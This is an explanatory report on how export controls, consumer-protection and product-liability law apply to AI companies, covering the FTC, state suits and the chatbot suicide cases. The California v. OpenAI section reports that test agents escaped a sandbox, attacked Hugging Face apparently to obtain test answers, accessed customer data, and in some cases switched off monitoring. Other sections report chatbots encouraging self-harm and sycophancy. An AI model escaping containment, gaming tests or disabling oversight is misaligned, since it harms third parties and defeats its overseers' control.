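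The letter also seems to have made it harder for companies to refuse requests under the voluntary system. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said that the government had asked it to. The government approved a broad launch on about 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. That plausibly explains why OpenAI agreed, though it might have done so anyway because it also sells to the government.

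Adam Conner makes the case again in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner points out that the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democratic Party, but the complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on its politics, because a company can hardly prepare for a test if it doesn't know what counts as passing.

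The episode supports premise 5, the claim that existing law already binds AI firms, but it is an awkward example for people who prefer existing law to new rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and used export law for something it wasn't designed to do. The article adds that the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell whether the decision was a safety measure or a punishment. Export controls would also be much less useful against a model that anyone can download, since copies would already be abroad.

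AI-specific law can be as strong as existing law. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and sets out a procedure for doing so. The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power yet, so it's unclear whether it would act as quickly as the Commerce Department did. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give officials no such power. Their sponsors chose disclosure partly because California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

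### Anthropic writes a bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic had lost two of its models because of a government letter four months earlier, and the draft proposed limits on when the government could take such action.

Under the draft bill summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These conditions closely follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which that law uses to decide what companies must disclose. The draft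 would instead use them to limit when the government can block a model.

Independent evaluators would check companies and their models, and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. They would have to register but wouldn't need a licence. The companies could pay them, much as they pay financial auditors, as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. This arrangement goes further than SB 53, which requires no outside check, but it gives evaluators a reason to please the companies that pay them.

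The draft infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and says it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The June letter supports the second claim, because the Commerce Department acted without having to show a court that disaster was imminent. Anthropic could reasonably answer that the government shouldn't be able to remove a product so easily. The company told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had been making openly since June.

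The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic responded to the criticism by promising to rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he hadn't read the text himself (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

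The draft is good evidence that Anthropic tried to write the law that would govern it, as Murray Edelman's theory predicts organised groups will. It's weaker evidence that AI companies usually get the laws they want. Congress hadn't passed the draft, and other technology businesses had opposed SB 53, the law Anthropic borrowed its definitions from. Edelman also expected organised groups to get the details they wanted while nobody else was paying attention, but Politico printed the text and advocates forced Anthropic to promise changes within days.

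## How consumer-protection law applies to AI firms

The older laws in premise 5 were not written for AI, so officials have to apply them to it case by case. They have plenty of practice with consumer-protection law, which covers almost any industry. Eight states used it against OpenAI in October 2026, and California did so in November, after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

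The main federal provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and treats deception and unfairness as separate offences.

Deception has three elements, which the FTC set out in a 1983 policy statement:

- **A claim or omission that is likely to mislead.** The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled or that the company meant to mislead them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it advertises software as 98% accurate without any evidence, it breaks the law even if the figure later turns out to be right.
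- **Consumers who are acting reasonably.** If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Vague boasts like "the world's most exciting chatbot" don't count, because reasonable people don't rely on them.
- **Materiality.** The claim must be likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims about health or safety.

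Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

In 1984 the FTC decided that International Harvester's failure to warn tractor owners properly about a danger was unfair but not deceptive. The company knew that some of its tractors could spray hot fuel at the driver when someone opened the fuel cap, but for years it didn't give owners a proper warning. This wasn't deceptive because the company had made no claim that became a half-truth by leaving out the danger. It was unfair because the injuries were terrible and a warning was cheap, even though some 1.3 million tractors had seriously hurt only about a dozen people, at least one of them fatally.

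The FTC has applied the same test to AI. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial-recognition software that wrongly flagged thousands of shoppers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid hadn't told shoppers about the software, so they couldn't avoid it. The company agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops.

### State and European equivalents

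Every American state has a similar law, which its attorney general can enforce. Many of these laws, including those of Florida and Massachusetts, direct courts to consider how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. Many are also stronger than Section 5 in that they let a state seek civil penalties for a first offence.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because "unlawful" practices are included, the state can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition too.

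The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading statements and omissions, aggressive selling, and a list of specific practices. National authorities judge a practice by how the average consumer would react, or the average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is especially likely to affect that group. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false information. It closed the case about six months later, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

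### A chatbot sold as "safe for teens"

Suppose a company charges parents $10 a month for a chatbot that it advertises as "safe for teens". It has 200,000 teenage users, 1% of whom have a conversation about self-harm in a given month. The company's own tests show that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4% of these conversations. That makes

200,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 80 dangerous conversations a month.

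"Safe for teens" is an express claim, and it is probably misleading, which is the first element of deception, because the company's own tests contradict it. The company would be no better off if it had never run the tests, because then it would have no reasonable basis for the claim. A line in the terms of service saying the chatbot makes mistakes wouldn't help much, because the FTC doesn't let companies use small print to contradict a headline.

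The second element is harder to show. Most parents would probably expect a company that calls its chatbot "safe" to have checked how it talks about self-harm and found that it rarely goes wrong, though no reasonable parent would expect it to be perfect. One failure in 25 is too many to meet that expectation. With one in 10,000, there would be about one dangerous conversation every five months, and the company would have a decent defence. The third element, materiality, is easy to show because the claim is about children's safety.

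To prove unfairness, the state would need evidence that the advice is likely to cause injury. Most of the 80 conversations may lead to no injury, but the tractor case suggests that a small risk of a very serious injury can be enough. Parents can't reasonably avoid the danger if they don't see the conversations or the test results. The company would have a stronger defense if it published the results and alerted parents when a child was at risk.

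The FTC would weigh the benefits of selling the chatbot without a better safeguard against the injury from doing so. Suppose a filter costing $300,000 a year would reduce the failure rate from 4% to 1%, preventing 60 dangerous conversations a month, or 720 a year, at about $417 each. The company takes in $24 million a year, so it would struggle to argue that the savings from leaving out the filter outweigh the danger. It would have a stronger argument if the filter also shut down half of all harmless conversations about feeling sad.

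The company could end the deception by deleting the slogan, but the chatbot would be just as dangerous. Only the unfairness claim would give the company a legal reason to install the filter. Consumer-protection law is therefore better at controlling what companies claim about their products than at making the products safe, at least when regulators rely on deception, which they usually find easier to prove than unfairness.

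### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against businesses that had allegedly promised easy income from online shops, with AI as part of the sales pitch. The FTC had brought cases against similar schemes for decades.

DoNotPay, the fourth company, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed to notify past subscribers. It can no longer claim that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence.

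Rytr, the fifth, sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words. The FTC alleged that these contained details the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. It called the service unfair and said that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others. Rytr agreed to stop offering the service.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the Rytr case. They objected that the tool had legitimate uses and that the agency was punishing a company for what its customers might do with it. President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025. That July, the president's AI Action Plan called for the agency to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. In December, the FTC reopened the Rytr order and set it aside, saying the original complaint hadn't met the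 requirements of Section 5.

The FTC still brought a case in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, an independent test on general writing found 53% accuracy, little better than chance. The FTC was thus willing to punish false claims about AI under both presidents. Commissioners disagreed about Rytr because its customers got what they had paid for, and the people at risk were others who might read the reviews.

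### The FTC's chatbot inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit children's use of them and make money from keeping people talking. The FTC wasn't accusing any of the companies of breaking the law.

The FTC doesn't appear to have published findings from the inquiry by early December 2026. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. Even without published findings, the inquiry may have influenced companies, since it was one of several pressures on Character.AI when the company ended open-ended chat for minors.

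### State cases

State attorneys general have brought a wider range of cases, as this selection shows.

| Case | Alleged facts | Legal theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | The company told hospitals that its software for summarising patients' records made severe errors less than once in 100,000 | Deceptive claim about accuracy | Settlement without payment; the company must explain its accuracy figures and disclose risks |
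| Massachusetts and Earnest Operations, 2025 | A student lender's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage | Unfair practice; lending-discrimination law | $2.5 million settlement; the lender must test its models |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 | OpenAI concealed serious risks of ChatGPT | Deceptive and unfair practices; negligence; strict liability; fraud; public nuisance | Undecided |
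| Eight states v. OpenAI, October 2026 | ChatGPT won users' trust, then gave dangerous advice and reinforced delusions | Mainly deceptive and unfair practices | Undecided |

Pieces and Earnest both denied wrongdoing. The Massachusetts case is particularly relevant to premise 5, because Massachusetts used existing law to make a company test an algorithm for discrimination. New York City's hiring law also requires tests, but it doesn't require employers to act on a bad result.

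Florida's attorney general described the state's lawsuit as the first by a state against OpenAI (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The lawsuit relies entirely on state law and expressly disclaims any federal claim (Open Class Actions, *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*).

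The eight states that sued in October are Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They want penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Part of their case resembles the "safe for teens" example. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. If that version works well, it will help OpenAI show that it now takes care, but the states may ask why it didn't introduce the version earlier.

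States have already won large sums from technology companies with similar arguments. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, as Levy reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). The 2023 litigation against Meta involved 42 attorneys general. Only eight states are suing OpenAI, and all but one of their attorneys general are Republicans.

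### Air Canada's chatbot

A small Canadian case shows that a company can be responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and had published that rule on another page of its website.

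Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812, including interest and fees. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another.

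The ruling was based on negligent misrepresentation, a judge-made doctrine, but the same reasoning would apply just as well under a consumer-protection statute. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though it would be hard to find a sensible argument for the opposite result.

### California v. OpenAI

California's case is much harder, because the state is suing over how OpenAI tested models it hadn't released. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of experimental models in what was meant to be an isolated environment. AI agents got out onto the internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and that they accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the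 attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, then tested those models in a flawed environment. OpenAI had told the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

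The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

#### The legal claims

The title page of the complaint cites two laws, neither of which is about AI. They are the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code of 1872 that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights shared by a community.

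In principle, California could use the Unfair Competition Law to penalise a breach of SB 53, but the complaint's summary of the case doesn't mention SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and the break-in injured nobody.

California's best evidence of deception is the contrast between OpenAI's promises and its records. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents used inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. California doesn't have to show that anyone lost money because of OpenAI's promises, but it may have trouble showing that they mattered to customers, since someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may never have thought about how OpenAI tests unreleased models.

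The nuisance claim avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what anyone believed. But courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought nuisance law shouldn't cover the sale of lawful products.

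California's claim against OpenAI is closer to a traditional nuisance than either of those cases. It concerns something dangerous that allegedly escaped from the company's own premises, like fumes from a factory, rather than a product customers chose to buy. But fumes usually harm a whole neighbourhood, while many of the 80 incidents may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. The state will have to show that the incidents amount to a substantial interference with the public's rights.

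#### What California wants

The state has asked for court orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, says that it wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title asks for penalties and other relief instead.) There are two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of them, the penalties would come to

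80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

or about 16 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. If it counted 100,000 misled customers instead, they would come to $500 million. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 deceptive communications.

A court order could matter more to OpenAI than the money. If a judge ordered it to keep certain models off the internet during tests, or to let outsiders check its monitoring, it would have to change how it develops AI. California has won practical changes under the same law. It used the Unfair Competition Law in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* against Hyundai and Kia, whose cars lacked a common anti-theft device. According to the California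 Attorney General's Office, that dispute ended in December 2025 with free security upgrades and compensation for owners.

#### OpenAI's answer

In a press statement, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone reports that Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its willingness to work with the attorney general. Before the suit, OpenAI had said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

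These changes might persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary. The point about other labs is weaker as a legal defence, because a danger that every lab knew about is easier to foresee. Other labs may also face liability. Days before California sued, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that models from several companies have carried out attacks without human direction.

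Unlike the attorney general, these groups must show that they themselves lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023 by ruling that staff time spent responding to an unfair practice can count as such a loss.

### Money, staff and politics

The FTC has had much more trouble recovering money since 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. A lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that the provision the FTC had used allowed a court to order the company to stop, but not to repay the money.

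The FTC can still recover money by agreement, as it did from DoNotPay, or when a company breaks one of the agency's more specific rules. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case, then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. It generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but a company that then violates an FTC order could owe up to $53,088 per violation in 2025.

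If the FTC can only order a company to stop after a first offence, the company may face little more than legal fees and bad publicity, so even certain detection might not deter one that cares only about money. States can make up for much of this weakness with their own penalties, but only where an attorney general decides to act.

Those decisions are partly political. The FTC's reversal on Rytr followed a change of president, and a future commission could reverse it again. In December 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that would require AI models to alter truthful answers. The agency might therefore limit state regulation as well as enforce the law.

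Regulators also have few staff for this work. At the start of 2025, the FTC had about 1,300 employees to cover competition and consumer protection across almost the whole economy, and Ferguson planned to cut that to about 1,100. California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. They say OpenAI has answered their subpoenas with blog posts, a little public information and redacted copies of messages. If so, a company can make a small team spend months just finding out what happened.

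### Harm without a misled customer

Consumer-protection law works best when a company lies to its own customers, but many of the harms people fear from AI don't involve such a lie. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate isn't deceived about what the software does, and the classmate may never have heard of the company that sells it. An unfairness claim could sometimes cover her, as it covered Rite Aid's shoppers, but the Rytr case shows how quickly regulators disagree when a customer causes the harm.

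Rules against deceiving consumers also fit cases of violence poorly. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Describing ChatGPT's safety accurately would not have reduced the danger to the victims. Negligence law fits better because liability depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

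## How product-liability and negligence law applies to AI firms

An injured person, or the family of someone who has died, can sue an AI company under negligence and product-liability law even if the company never misled anyone. Most of the American rules come from cases about things like barges, cars and exploding bottles. Since 2024, judges have been working out how far those rules cover chatbots.

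### Negligence

A claimant in a negligence case has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate, such as physical injury or, within limits, psychiatric illness.

Duty is usually easy to show if the company's own conduct created the danger, and harder if the company only failed to prevent harm. In 1988 California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man who had come to them for help. An AI company could argue that its chatbot is in a similar position. The families answer that their children's chatbots did more than fail to help, because they encouraged the suicide or explained how to do it.

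The duty is even more doubtful if a user kills someone else. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian, 2026) describes growing scrutiny of chatbots over violence of both kinds. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. California has required psychotherapists since 1976 to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But that duty rests on the therapist's relationship with the patient, and it's unclear whether running a chatbot creates a similar one.

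Statutes can make breach easier to prove. Under negligence per se, a company that breaks a safety law may count as careless for that reason alone, if the law was meant to prevent the type of injury that occurred. So a chatbot statute that officials never enforce could still help a family in court. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

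### The Hand formula for a chatbot safeguard

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in a busy harbour. He suggested comparing the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* here should be the reduction in probability.

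Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and contributes decisively to five suicides a year. A safeguard that passes users in crisis to a human counsellor would prevent three of the five and cost $20 million a year. American transport regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. The reduction in risk is 3 in 10 million per user, so the calculation for each user is

*B* = $20 million / 10 million = $2.00

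*P* × *L* = 0.0000003 × $13 million = $3.90.

The company would be negligent to leave the safeguard out. But the burden should also include what users lose. If the safeguard interrupts 8 million harmless conversations a year, and each interruption costs the user the equivalent of $3, that adds $2.40 per user and raises *B* to $4.40, so leaving the safeguard out is reasonable.

That wouldn't end the case, because the claimant could propose a different precaution. If making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide methods cost a total of $2 million a year and prevented one death, *B* would be $0.20 and *P* × *L* would be $1.30. The company might then have no good reason to reject this precaution, even if it had one for rejecting a more expensive safeguard.

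Judges rarely give juries this formula. They usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the formula is one way of making that question precise. *P* is hard to estimate. At the worldwide rate, about 900 of these 10 million users would die by suicide each year anyway, which would hide an extra five deaths. The company has to rely on other evidence, such as tests of how the chatbot responds to people in crisis.

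### Strict liability and the two design tests

Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product must pay for injuries it causes, even if the seller was careful. American law recognises three kinds of defect.

Product-liability law recognizes three types of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as one cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. This type fits software poorly because every customer normally gets the same program. A design defect affects every copy. The third type is a failure to warn about a danger the seller knew or should have known about.

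Courts use two tests for design defects, and California allows either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Consumers know without an engineer's help that a car shouldn't explode at a red light, and most would also expect a chatbot not to help a teenager write a suicide note. But they probably have no settled expectation about how long a chatbot should remember a conversation, and California courts use the other test for technical questions like that.

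The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. It resembles Hand's comparison but judges the product rather than the company's behaviour. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states instead require the claimant to show that the company could have used a reasonable, safer design.

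Claimants have found some evidence of safer designs in OpenAI's own products. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT could already cut off requests for copyrighted material, and that OpenAI chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family of Zane Shamblin, who killed himself at 23, blames the change to a new model, GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If the older model was safer, it would show that a safer alternative design was already available.

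Plaintiffs can propose safer features around the model, such as parental alerts or a limit on session length, more easily than a safer version of the model itself. An engineer can replace a car's fuel tank without changing the rest of the car, but retraining a model to be less agreeable may change thousands of other answers. Claims about the surrounding features are therefore easier to prove than a general complaint that the model was too sycophantic.

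### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have traditionally not counted ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose which mushrooms to pick and eat. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. Chatbots convey ideas, as books do, but people also use them as tools, as pilots use charts.

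The leading American ruling on chatbots comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders.

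On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the order. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check and of a good way to report problems. She also found that the company owed a duty of care because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk. She kept Google in the case, partly as the alleged maker of a component.

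The law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the ruling in a post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks there is no real line between an app's design and its content, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the design without discussing what the app says. He also argues that design choices are a form of expression, and fears that making Google liable as a component maker would discourage companies from letting others build on their models.

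Goldman's first objection works well against some alleged defects, such as a chatbot flattering a boy too much, because that claim is plainly about the chatbot's words. It applies less clearly to a missing age check or an app that never ends a conversation, since one can describe either without quoting the chatbot. Goldman also argues that a missing age check can't be a defect because the government may not require one. That argument became weaker a few weeks later, when the Supreme Court upheld mandatory age checks on pornographic websites.

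The ruling is well known but has limited authority. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway didn't find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Her decision doesn't bind other judges. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represented Garcia, reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and others about harm to minors, so no higher court will review the ruling.

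### Free speech

Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment. According to AEI, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media companies for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or murder. There is a good deal of precedent for this, including a 1988 case in which a California appeals court threw out a lawsuit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

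In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The Free Speech Center reports that she nevertheless let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory, and Goldman says that stringing words together is the definition of speech.

Chatbot output is probably speech in the ordinary sense, since it seems odd to count a poem as speech when a person writes it but not when a chatbot does. But that doesn't settle who wins. Osbourne sang the same words to everyone and knew nothing about the young man who died. A chatbot writes for one user, sometimes after he has told it that he is planning to kill himself. In 2019 Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend over the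 phone to get back into a truck filling with carbon monoxide. The court rejected her free-speech defence. Carter's case is closer than Osbourne's to what the families allege, though she wanted her boyfriend to kill himself, and nobody has shown that an AI company wanted a user to die.

OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in the litigation over the Florida State University shooting. The widow of a man who died in the shooting has told the court that the amendment can't shield the company's conduct (*Law360's Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

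### Section 230 and the social media verdicts

Under Section 230, a website can't be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A chatbot's reply isn't obviously someone else's information, since the company's own model generates it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have both said that it doesn't cover generative AI. A company would have a better argument if its chatbot had only quoted a web page. No appeals court has settled which chatbot replies the law covers.

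Social media companies have a much stronger claim to Section 230 protection than AI firms, because their users write the posts. Lawyers for those users have therefore sued over the design of the platforms. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the first of these cases to reach a verdict. The claimant, a young woman known as K.G.M., said that Instagram and YouTube had got her addicted as a child and damaged her mental health.

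The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from Google, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). It awarded another $3 million in punitive damages. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) required jurors to decide whether YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation" and whether that was "a substantial factor" in causing harm. They also found that the company knew, or should have known, that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors.

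In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred claims about addictive design, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). YouTube appealed in July and says it is a streaming service, not social media, according to Fortune (2026).

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from predators. That jury found that Meta had misled consumers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Because this was a consumer-protection case, it adds little support for design claims.

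One verdict is also a small sample. The second plaintiff chosen for a test trial in Los Angeles dropped their claims against Meta, and lawyers interviewed for Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* thought the early results were more informative about tactics than about the thousands of cases still waiting. Meta earned its share of the $6 million in about 11 minutes of 2025, but 3,000 similar verdicts would cost the two companies $18 billion. Meta's August settlement with the states doesn't end the private cases. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) puts that settlement slightly lower than other reports did.

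The verdict gives limited help to people suing AI companies. K.G.M.'s lawyers could argue that features like endless scrolling would have hurt her regardless of the posts' content, but in most of the chatbot cases the alleged harm came at least partly from the chatbot's words. AI companies have a weaker Section 230 defence than Meta because their own systems wrote those words, but they may have a stronger First Amendment defence because the claims are partly about words.

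### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The same day, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

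More families sued that November, and in February 2026 a judge decided that one court should manage twelve cases together. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) includes both the order and the lawyers' petition for it. In the petition, the lawyers blame these design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep the conversation going, and round-the-clock availability. OpenAI supported putting the cases together. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because their case was already further along. The order paused every case until a new judge took over.

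Most of the people in these cases are adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the petition's summary of the first eight cases, in which five people died, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The new chatbot statutes for minors would have covered only the two youngest.

The litigation is moving slowly. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the claimants in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more people or families sued in mid-October, and their lawyers expect the cases to join the rest (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By early December 2026, no jury appeared to have decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

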